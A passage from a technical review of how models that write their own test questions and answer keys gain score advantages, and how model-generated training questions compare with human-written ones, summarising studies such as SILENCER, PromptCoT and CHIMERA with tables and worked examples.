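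The ferry question shows why this tends to happen. Suppose two models each give the true answer, "two", 70% of the time. When the first is wrong it answers "four", and when the second is wrong it answers "six". If the first model writes the answer key and later answers the question again independently, its answer matches the key with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The second model's answer matches that key with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. On questions like this, the first model would score nine points out of 100 higher on average, although the two are equally accurate.

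Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, proved a general version of this result. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question. In a group of T models, the average gain from using a model's own key, instead of a key from a randomly chosen member of the group, is

(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

Because a square can't be negative, models on average never score lower for writing their own answer keys. The gain is larger when the models' answers differ more from each other, and it would be zero if every model gave the same answers with the same probabilities, however many keys were wrong. The proof treats the key and the later answer as independent attempts. It also covers only the average, so a much more accurate model can still outscore the model that wrote the test.

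### Measuring self-bias

A model can score high on a test it wrote, even without self-bias, if the test is easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They define self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the same ratio on a human-written test.

In the example, the two models average 83, so the writer's relative score is 92/83, or 1.108. On a test with correct keys, both would score 81, a relative score of 1. The writer's self-bias is therefore 0.108, which is a ratio, not a number of percentage points.

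Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write their own tests of mathematics and language understanding, and used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-written comparisons. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human-written test must average 1. On their own tests, then, models scored on average about 10% above the group average in mathematics and about 6% above it in language understanding. If the group averaged 60 out of 100, a 10% advantage would be six points.

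The figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages. Yuan and colleagues found signs that two of the seven models had been trained on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Such training raises a model's relative score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller and the other models' look larger, but these errors cancel out in the average.

A tester who has no human-written test can still roughly estimate self-bias by having two models write a test each and giving both tests to both models. The estimate is the writer's lead over the other model, averaged over the two tests, and it doesn't depend on which test is harder or which model is better. It can be negative. It was −18 points on *AutoSciBench*'s materials science tasks, which the two writers had refined against copies of themselves.

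### Splitting self-bias by cause

Yuan and colleagues also measured three of the causes separately:

- For wrong keys, each model set new keys for human-written questions and then answered those questions.
- For topics, each model answered its own questions after OpenAI's o3-mini had reworded them and set the keys. Here o3-mini stood in for human annotators, who would have cost too much.
- For wording, each model reworded the human-written questions, which kept their human keys.

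| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Topics | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Self-bias on the models' own tests | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three causes, not of the self-bias in the last row. In mathematics the causes add up to 0.137, well above the self-bias of 0.103, so they either overlap or look larger when measured in isolation. The figure for wrong answer keys may also be too high because a model may make more mistakes when it writes keys for hard human-written questions than for its own. The figure for topics depends on o3-mini, and any mistake it shares with the writer would make the writer look strong in that topic. But wrong keys have a so much larger share than the other causes that these problems probably don't change the order.

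An older experiment supports this conclusion. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024), 11 models wrote questions in the style of COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. Each question describes an event, such as a girl receiving a trophy, and asks which of two statements is the more plausible cause or result. People accepted 10% to 46% of the questions as valid, depending on the model.

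The accepted questions had reliable answer keys, but the model that wrote them still chose their topics and wording. If those choices gave it a large advantage, its scores should have been noticeably higher on its own questions. Averaged over the published results, models scored 81.1% on their own accepted questions and 80.5% on those by other models. These models were weak by current standards, and one had only 30 accepted questions, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

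Wrong answer keys may also explain why self-bias seems to depend on model size. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models did better on data they had generated, while larger models did not. Larger models make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, so their keys contain fewer errors for them to repeat when they answer. There is no reason to expect them to avoid self-bias in the same way on tasks that are hard for them.

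### When the writer also grades

Xu and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, studied self-bias in translation. A text has no single correct translation, so wrong answer keys can't be the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best.

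| Translator | Average rank when Gemini writes and grades | When GPT-4.1 does | When Claude does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked itself first. Someone choosing a translation model this way would simply have picked whichever model ran the test.

Xu and colleagues define bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other models give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Claude's bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2, or −0.55. The measure probably exaggerates this bias somewhat, because a model that ranks itself too high pushes the other two down, and they then appear to favour themselves even if they don't.

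The researchers also tested writing and grading separately. For writing, they scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation-rating program unrelated to the three models. For grading, they used texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
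| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. That is true compared with writing alone, since adding self-grading increased the bias of all three models. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only graded than when they did both jobs. The texts differed, so this comparison isn't exact. Still, the choice of grader seems to have mattered more than the choice of writer in this experiment.

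A model has an advantage on texts it wrote partly because it tends to avoid writing text it can't translate. When Gemini was prompted for a Bemba text and its translation, instead of the text alone, its error score on its own texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The other two models' scores fell much less.

Low diversity is another reason. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeated one word dozens of times, and Gemini still turned it into a sensible English sentence about mobile phones. The researchers suggest that Gemini's advantage comes partly from this ability to repair its own garbled text, but the evidence is thin. By their figures, Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 garbled texts,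 while GPT-4.1 did so for 8 and Claude for 5.

Low diversity does not explain the bias in grading either. Claude wrote the most varied texts of the three models, and none of them were garbled, but it had by far the largest bias when it also did the grading.

Bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at no more than 0.15 in either direction. For well-resourced languages, bias is hard to measure. When Gemini wrote Chinese texts and graded the English translations, it gave all three models an average of 5.998 or 6.000 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but with averages so close to the maximum, there was almost no room for a difference. Harder texts might reveal a bias.

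The researchers also had the models write, answer and grade open-ended questions of the kind people ask chatbots. They report almost no self-bias in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1. Its bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba (−0.22). Using a well-resourced language therefore doesn't reliably prevent self-bias.

### Questions that a model can write but not answer

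Models sometimes do badly on their own questions, although all of the above assumes they do well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can write text they understand less well than a person capable of writing it would. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that only one design had been sketched. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made mistakes on multiple-choice questions about their own paragraphs, and people answered the same questions more accurately. The study assumed, but did not test, that people could answer such questions about their own writing.

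Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, gave 16 models an answer and asked them to write a question that fit it. They then had each model answer its own question without seeing the original answer. With obscure facts, models often wrote a valid question but failed to answer it.

When the answer was a number, the error was more often in the question. Asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote one asking for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered it with 77. A test with 488 as its answer key would mark that correct response wrong. An early version of Claude Opus correctly answered its own faulty questions in 33% of cases.

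Both kinds of failure reduce self-bias, because a wrong answer key helps the model that wrote it only if the model repeats the mistake. How much they ease the concern about self-bias depends on where the key comes from. A model that starts with the answer can write a question it couldn't solve later. For example, it could multiply two large primes and write a question that requires factoring the product. A fresh copy of the model, given only the product, would have little chance of finding the factors. If the model instead writes the question first and then solves it to get the key, the key is just the model's own answer and the concern applies in full.

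Models don't seem to write questions beyond their own ability unless something pushes them to. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question that they would probably fail, along with its correct answer. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer, and none used the prime-number trick.

A common quality check can also bring the problem back. The developer has the writer answer each question again without seeing the key, and discards the question if the new answer differs from the key. Balepur and colleagues suggest such checks for questions about numbers, where they would catch many wrong keys. But in the 100-question example, the check would discard eight questions, only three of which have wrong keys. The writer would then score 100% on the remaining 92, even though 12 of them still have wrong keys. The check misses any error that the writer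 repeats, so a different model should do the checking.

### Whether a model's grades match what it set out to write

In some adaptive tests, which choose each student's next task based on earlier results, one model writes the tasks, simulates students to try them out, and grades the answers. In *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a check for such systems. They tell a model to write an answer at a certain skill level, then have the same model grade it in a separate call. Generative-evaluative agreement is how closely the grade matches the requested level.

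In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python programs for 150 imaginary students with specified levels in 24 skills. The correlation between intended and graded levels was 0.70, and grades averaged 0.06 above the intended levels on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation was 0.88 for checking a value before storing it, which is easy to see in the code, and −0.03 for polymorphism, which means letting different kinds of object respond to the same command. Skills that were supposed to be missing still received an average grade of about 0.20.

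Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did much worse. The correlation was 0.45, and the grades were 0.31 too high. The system would have placed 88% of the imaginary students at the advanced level, compared with 24% when it used Sonnet.

Low agreement shows that something is wrong, but not which part. Lee and colleagues partly blame the grader's preference for its own text. But a model told to write incompetent code may write competent code anyway, in which case a high grade is correct. People would have to grade some of the programs to tell these two explanations apart. Lee and colleagues recommend a grader from a different model family, but they did not test whether it helps.

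High agreement can also mislead. If a model makes the same mistake about polymorphism when writing and grading, its grades will match its intentions and both will be wrong. Lee and colleagues think such an exact match between errors is unlikely, but high agreement alone can't rule it out.

The same caution applies to *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which compared grades from people and ChatGPT using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.72 for an original problem and 0.78 to 0.84 for one that ChatGPT had written. The study also reports perfect agreement when ChatGPT graded answers to its own problem. Agreement may have been higher because the generated problem was clearer. But consistent grades aren't necessarily correct, and a model that can solve a problem can't necessarily grade answers to it.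 *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) therefore measures solving and grading separately on the same questions.

### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to leave the model that wrote the questions out of the comparison. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and graded a Bemba translation test for three weaker models, they all ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Models related to the question writer might still benefit, although the evidence for this in search tests was weak and inconsistent.

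If the model that writes the questions must also be tested on them, something else should at least grade the answers. In the translation experiment, replacing self-grading with the independent scoring program reduced the measured bias by 83% for Claude, about half for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-4.1. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) similarly recommends that one model family write the imaginary CVs used to test hiring software and another score them.

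When questions have definite answers, getting the answer keys from people or programs should help most. If the split by Yuan and colleagues is roughly right, correct keys would leave a self-bias of no more than about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. The near-tie on Roemmele and Gordon's accepted questions also suggests this. A source document can also help keep the key correct, as long as the question writer takes the answer from it.

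Even when a program checks the answers, a test can favour questions that the model that wrote them can solve, as happened with GPT-4o's programming problems. RIKER, the method described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this by not using a model to write the test. Instead, a program fills in document templates from a set of known facts, which also supply the answer keys. Its developers claim only that a system that can't find facts in these documents will fail on real ones, and a system that can find them may also fail on real ones.

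Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for when models must write both the questions and the answer keys. The models can share their lists of topics, reword each other's questions (cross-paraphrasing), or revise their keys after seeing other models' answers and reasoning. The developer can also pool questions from several models. The table shows self-bias and the Pearson correlation with scores on the human-written test. The starting figures are slightly higher than the earlier ones because this experiment used a larger reference group.

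| Remedy | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Shared topics | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| Revised keys | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
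| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

The full method raised the average correlation across three subjects and two ways of generating questions from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text developers usually pay for when they use a model.

Pooling accounted for most of the improvement. Part of its effect on self-bias is dilution, since a model that wrote a fifth of the questions has its advantage on only a fifth of the test. But the correlation with human-written tests also rose, so the pooled tests were better at comparing models in general. With equal pooling, going from three writers to seven reduced self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008 and raised the correlation from 0.91 to 0.94. None of the other remedies came close on its own. Of these, revised keys reduced self-bias the most in language understanding, and cross-paraphrasing reduced it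 the most in mathematics. The mathematics result is surprising because wording was the smallest of the three causes there.

Xu and colleagues tried filtering for diversity instead. From each model's 200 texts in a language, they kept the 50 that least resembled its other texts and compared them with 50 chosen at random. With the independent scoring program, bias shrank slightly for Gemini (from −0.21 to −0.17) and GPT-4.1 (from −0.24 to −0.20), while Claude's went from −0.05 to +0.05. When the model that wrote the texts also did the grading, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.34 to −0.25, while Claude's and GPT-4.1's barely changed. A diversity filter therefore modestly improves a test that already has an independent grader, and it requires generating about four times as many texts as the test will use.

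### Errors that every model shares

A test can have almost no self-bias and still have many wrong answer keys. When the question-writing models in the *SILENCER* experiment revised their mathematics keys, the share judged correct by o3-mini rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Pooling spreads the benefit of such errors among the models but leaves the errors uncorrected.

Weighted pooling could make shared errors worse. It gives more weight to models whose tests agree with the pooled result, which is sensible if each model makes different mistakes. But if most of the models make the same mistake, one that gets the question right may lose weight for disagreeing. Majority voting has a similar weakness, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses it to set the answer key when a model trains on its own questions.

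Some evidence suggests that different models grade alike. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared the grades that models and people gave to essays by graduate students writing in a second language. The models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, so adding more model judges would not have brought the average grade much closer to the human one.

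*Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) had models and human experts answer generated multiple-choice questions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between Gemini and the small model Phi-2, but 0.70 between pairs of experts. The study takes the high agreement between models as a sign that the questions were clear and that Gemini could stand in for human judges. That may be right, since the models also agreed well with the experts. But two models can also agree because they learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and their agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

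Shared errors distort scores most when the test is given to a better model. Suppose the answer keys for 10 of 100 questions contain a mistake that every current model makes. A current model that answers 80 questions correctly matches those 80 keys and the 10 wrong ones, so it scores 90. A new model answers 95 questions correctly, including the 10 with wrong keys, so it scores only 85. The test ranks the better model lower, even though none of the models wrote the test alone and all the current models agree on the wrong keys.

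Checking a random sample of questions can catch errors like these, but reviewing only disputed questions can't until such a model appears. If a tenth of the answer keys in a large test are wrong, a random sample of 50 questions has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong key. The people checking the sample should answer each question before they see the key, since a plausible wrong answer is easier to accept than to come up with.

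## Replacing human-written questions in training data

A few wrong answer keys do little harm in a training set, because thousands of better examples outweigh them. The developer can also throw out every question whose answer is in doubt, as long as enough good ones remain. Doing that to a test would remove many of the hardest questions and inflate the scores. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried numerous ways of filtering wrong answers out of training data for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. None of the filters improved the trained model significantly.

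The fair way to compare two training sets is by how well the same model does on a human-written test after training on each. A generated test could favour the generated training set, because the model learns the style of the generated questions as well as their subject. Bommarito's text classifier, for example, did far worse on passages from real books than on generated documents like those it was trained on.

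### Questions and answers

A training example consists of a question and an answer, which can come from different writers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a worked answer, usually written by a stronger model called the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key, so nobody has to write a worked answer. A developer who changes the questions and the teacher at the same time can't tell which change helped.

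Guha and colleagues varied the training questions while keeping the same teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They collected questions in mathematics, programming and science from 62 sources. People wrote some of the questions, and models wrote others or extracted them from existing text. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions if there weren't enough. DeepSeek-R1 answered them all, and the researchers trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each set.

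It made little difference whether people or models wrote the questions. In mathematics, the best model-written source led to an average test score of 58.8%, and the best human-written one to 58.5%. In science, questions a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks (45.3%) did slightly better than physics questions from the forum StackExchange (43.2%). The two best programming sources were both human-written. The choice of source mattered much more, with scores for the listed mathematics sources ranging from 38.6% to 58.8%.

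Changing the answers can matter just as much. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT 2.0*, compared two models trained on the 1.2 million examples of OpenThoughts3, the final dataset from Guha and colleagues. The questions were the same, but QwQ-32B had written the answers for one model and GPT-OSS-120B for the other. The model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's answers scored 14 to 25 percentage points lower on five tests of mathematics and programming. The other was an existing public model, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

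A model with lower test scores can be the better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, which scored higher on the tests. Human-written answers aren't necessarily better than a model's, either. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on carefully written human solutions didn't get it to reason at length.

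### Beating SQuAD with 20 million questions

Generated questions had an early success on SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) used one model to pick phrases that would make good answers and a second to write a question for each. A third model then answered each question, and they kept the question only if the answer matched the original phrase.

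A model trained only on the generated questions gave exactly the right phrase 88.4% of the time on SQuAD's human-written test, compared with 87.7% for one trained on SQuAD's own training questions. But the generated set had almost 20 million questions, about 227 times as many as the 87,599 in SQuAD's training set. All three models in the pipeline were also trained on SQuAD, so the method still depended on human-written questions. The result shows that a developer can get more out of a human-written set by using it to generate additional questions.

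Puri and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that separated the effect of the questions from that of the answers. They used half of SQuAD to train the pipeline and the other half to generate questions.

| Answer phrases | Questions | Number of questions | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 42,472 | 86.3% |
| Human | Generated | 42,472 | 83.4% |
| Generated | Generated, no filter | 229,297 | 79.1% |
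| Generated | Generated, filtered | 93,866 | 86.3% |
| Generated | Two per phrase, filtered | 184,992 | 87.1% |

Replacing human-written questions with generated ones, while keeping the answer phrases people had chosen, lowered the score by about three points. Using a larger model to write the questions, with 8.3 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, halved that loss. Generating the answer phrases as well lowered the score by another four points, even with five times as many questions. Each phrase serves as the answer key and also determines what the question is about, so this further loss could come from wrong keys or from phrases that no crowdworker would have asked about.

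The filter discarded more than half of the questions and raised the score by seven points, so enough error does hurt training. Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering, probably because their teacher models made fewer mistakes than the models of 2020.

### The last 10% of human data

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested how much of a human-written training set they could replace with generated examples. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote new examples from the same texts. They kept the total number of examples fixed, replaced a growing share of the human-written ones, and trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

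On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human-written examples with generated ones lowered scores on human-written tests only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered them sharply. Most training sets had 5,000 examples, and including 125 human-written ones reliably gave better results than using generated examples alone.

Ashok and May then estimated how many extra generated examples would have the same effect as 200 human-written ones. They trained models on generated sets of different sizes and fitted the curve y = a₀ + a₁ log x, where y is the score and x is the number of generated examples. If adding 200 human-written examples raises the score to y*, a generated set would need exp((y* − a₀)/a₁) examples to match it. Dividing the number of extra generated examples by 200 gives a break-even price ratio. If a human-written example costs more than that many times the price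 of a generated one, generating more is cheaper.

| Dataset | Extra generated examples needed (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairytaleQA (children's stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

Ashok and May give a human-to-generated price ratio of 73 for WANLI, although their sentence reverses the two prices. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human example at $1.30 and a generated one at about one cent, a ratio of roughly 130. At those prices, human examples would be better value only for FairytaleQA. But those prices are for a different kind of data, in which each example is a pair of replies with the better one marked.

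The ratios are very rough because the formula contains an exponential, so a small error in a score can become a huge error in the number of examples. The middle half of the estimates for FairytaleQA ran from about 15,000 to 813,000. The "human" examples in WANLI were partly generated, since GPT-3 drafted them and crowdworkers revised and labelled them.

The 125 human examples probably helped mainly by showing the model the test's conventions, since the human training examples in each of these experiments came from the same dataset as the test. When Ashok and May trained on some datasets and tested on another, scores fell steadily as the generated share rose, and a small amount of human data no longer had an outsized effect. This suggests that 125 human examples from a different dataset may not help much. Human examples were still better than generated ones in that experiment, so conventions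 don't explain their whole advantage.

### Stronger writer models and equal numbers

Ashok and May saw the same drop at the end when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. But later studies suggest that human-written questions matter less for reasoning problems with definite answers.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, made the most direct comparison. They had GPT-4o write problems from a description of each task and some relevant passages. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on either human-written problems or the same number of generated ones. The table shows accuracy on human-written tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), logic (LogiQA) and medicine (MedQA).

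| Training problems | GSM8K, human / generated | MATH, human / generated | LogiQA, human / generated | MedQA, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.5 / 85.5 | 70.0 / 70.3 | 51.2 / 51.2 | 59.1 / 59.0 |
| 300 | 89.5 / 89.5 | 70.8 / 71.0 | 52.2 / 53.2 | 60.5 / 60.3 |
| 500 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 71.0 / 71.7 | 53.3 / 53.4 | 64.4 / 61.9 |
| 1,000 | 91.7 / 91.8 | 71.7 / 71.8 | 54.3 / 54.2 | 62.5 / 63.5 |

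The two kinds of problem look about equally good, but the researchers selected the generated ones more carefully. GPT-4o wrote harder and easier versions of its first drafts, and the researchers chose the problems that Qwen could solve only occasionally. At least in the 500-problem comparison, the human-written problems were a random sample. Without the harder and easier versions, training on 500 generated problems led to lower scores than training on 500 human-written ones on all four tests, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. An advantage of generating problems is that a developer can produce many and discard some, but a developer with a large human-written set could select from that too.

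Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the writer model, 100 human-written examples as a guide, which raised the results by only 0.3 to 2.6 points. They didn't train on the examples, so this finding doesn't contradict Ashok and May.

*PromptCoT 2.0* reports much larger gains from generated problems, but its comparisons are less closely matched. Its writer model, trained on about 15,600 human-written problems, produced 4.77 million new ones. A model fine-tuned on them scored 65.6% on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Fine-tuning with the same teacher on questions from OpenThoughts3, a mixture of human-written and generated ones, gave a score of 37.3%. But the PromptCoT set had four times as many examples, so better questions may explain only part of the gap.

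In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a stronger model's AIME score from 85.0% to 89.8%. Only 39% of the training problems came from *PromptCoT 2.0*. The rest came from existing collections, and the researchers don't report results for a model trained on those alone.

### CHIMERA

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, built a small training set without any human-written questions. They gave GPT-5 eight broad subjects, such as mathematics and chemistry, and had it divide them into 1,179 topics. GPT-5 then wrote PhD-level problems with answers on each topic. A problem stayed in the set only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini judged it clear and correctly answered. This left 9,225 problems. The calls to commercial models cost about $2,000.

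A third model, Qwen3-235B, wrote a long worked answer to each problem. If its final answer matched GPT-5's, the researchers used the example to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning, adding problems that Qwen3-235B had missed but the fine-tuned model could solve within eight attempts.

Accuracy improved significantly on five of seven human-written tests. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it rose from 65.8% to 70.1%, close to the 71.5% of the original DeepSeek-R1, which is over 150 times larger. It rose from 7.3% to 9.0% on Humanity's Last Exam.

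Zhu and colleagues also trained the small model on OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier and much larger dataset from the same project as OpenThoughts3. Many of its questions came from existing collections, such as programming contests. The table shows average scores over the seven tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| OpenThoughts-114K with its original answers | 41.2% |
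| Sample of OpenThoughts-114K with answers by Qwen3-235B | 63.5% |
| CHIMERA, fine-tuning only | 64.8% |
| CHIMERA, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 66.0% |

The results in the table suggest that the older dataset made the model worse because of its answers, whereas the researchers suggest that its problems were too easy. Questions from the same dataset slightly improved the model once Qwen3-235B had answered them. However, this sample was much smaller than the full dataset, which may also have limited the damage.

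With the same number of problems and the same teacher, the model trained on CHIMERA's problems scored 2.5 points higher on average than the model trained on the OpenThoughts sample. The researchers say they trained both models in the same way. If the OpenThoughts model had only been fine-tuned, a fair comparison would reduce the lead to 1.3 points. Either way, the problems made some difference, but far less than the 20 points between the two OpenThoughts results.

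Difficulty may explain CHIMERA's lead. Before training, the small model solved 37.5% of CHIMERA's problems, compared with 76% to 88% of those in four other datasets. Some of its failures may come from wrong answer keys, since nobody checked the problems by hand on a large scale. Covering many subjects seems to matter less, since fine-tuning on the mathematics problems alone gave almost the same average score, although scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were slightly lower.

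Zhu and colleagues also had two model judges, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rank problems with the sources hidden. Each comparison included one problem from Humanity's Last Exam, one written by GPT-5 and one written by Gemini 3 Pro. The best problem received three points and the worst received one.

| Source of the problem | Average from o4-mini | Average from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.14 | 1.30 |
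| GPT-5 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.20 | 2.18 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human-written problem last in at least 86% of comparisons. This ranking is weak evidence that the generated problems are better. The GPT-5 problems came from the finished training set, so o4-mini had already approved all of them. The judging criteria also included clarity and a well-defined problem, which GPT-5 had been explicitly told to provide. Shahgir and colleagues found that a model's rating of a question can rise sharply when only the style changes. CHIMERA's results on human-written tests are much better evidence of its value.

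### What generated training data costs

Model-written questions can easily lack variety. For *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), researchers solved every physics practice problem their models generated. They found too many standard problems, which generally took one or two steps, and some near-duplicates. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o one example problem about the degree of a polynomial, the three new problems they show all asked for the degree of another polynomial. They got more varied problems by first having the model describe the general type of task. Without that description, accuracy on MATH was seven points lower, even though GPT-4o had 100 human-written examples to work from.

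A generated set can also be varied but unbalanced. When Ashok and May did not specify how many claims should be false, 90% of the claims GPT-3.5 wrote were true, compared with 33% to 60% in the original datasets, so they had to set the proportion themselves. Their generated sets contained about as few duplicates as the human-written ones, and often fewer, but training on them still gave worse results. Counting duplicates is therefore not enough to show that a set is good.

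Errors carry over from the models that write the questions and answers to the model trained on them. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, set the answer keys for their mathematics problems by majority vote among eight attempts by one model. When the majority is wrong, reinforcement learning rewards the new model for giving the same wrong answer.

More data also helps less and less. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations and pairs of replies to train three small models to be helpful and to summarise text. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of data. One model won 88% of comparisons against reference replies when they spent a few hundred dollars on data, but 79% when they spent $1,000.

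$100 paid for about 76 human examples or 9,800 generated ones, so generated data gave much better results on a small budget. Two of the three models were more helpful when trained on $13,000 of human data than on any amount of generated data tested. For summarising, human data never matched generated data. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote all the generated data, and a better model might raise the point at which adding more stops helping.

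In these comparisons, another model judged the replies, and some of the gains may reflect its biases. Its judgements matched those of two of the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. Gains can also disappear on tests that don't resemble the training data, as they did when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios like those in their behaviour tests.

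### Building a training set

The first step is to choose the seed questions, the examples or topics that the writer model starts from. Guha and colleagues got better results from the one or two best sources than from a mixture of eight or 16, so a small trial of each source is worth the money. A large set can't make up for poor seeds. When Shahgir and colleagues trained a search model on railway regulations, 8,030 questions written from general templates helped less than 3,658 based on experts' examples. CHIMERA used no seed questions, and some models now train without any outside questions, but both approaches rely on the model to choose worthwhile questions.

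The next step is to vary the questions by listing topics or describing the general type of problem, instead of asking for more questions like a given example. Specifying the mix of answers also helps. Since questions are cheap to write, it makes sense to generate far more than the training set needs. Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 generating more than 105,000 helpfulness conversations and $1,053 having a model choose the better reply in each.

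The next step is to filter the questions by difficulty, using the model that will be trained. In reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because there is no difference between them to reward. A question that the model never gets right may also have a wrong answer key. Guo and colleagues therefore preferred problems that the model solved rarely but at least once, which worked slightly better than taking the easiest or the hardest. Zhao and colleagues dropped problems that the model solved in at least half of eight attempts. For fine-tuning, Guha and colleagues had good results from choosing questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length.

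Last, the developer has to decide how much human-written data to keep. Some of it must be held out of training to serve as the test. If the task has its own conventions, such as how long an answer should be, Ashok and May's results are a good reason to add 100 or 200 human-written examples to the training set and check whether they help. For mathematics and other problems with definite answers, the developer can probably train without them.

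Larger shares of human data don't necessarily help. When Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and generated data, the mixtures generally did worse than whichever source was better on its own. In the summarising experiments, however, about 20% to 60% of the examples in these mixtures were human, far more than the 2.5% that helped in Ashok and May's experiments.

Human-written data also needs checking. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested uses votes to determine which of two Reddit comments is better. Training on this dataset made all three models less helpful than before.

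## Models that train on questions they set themselves

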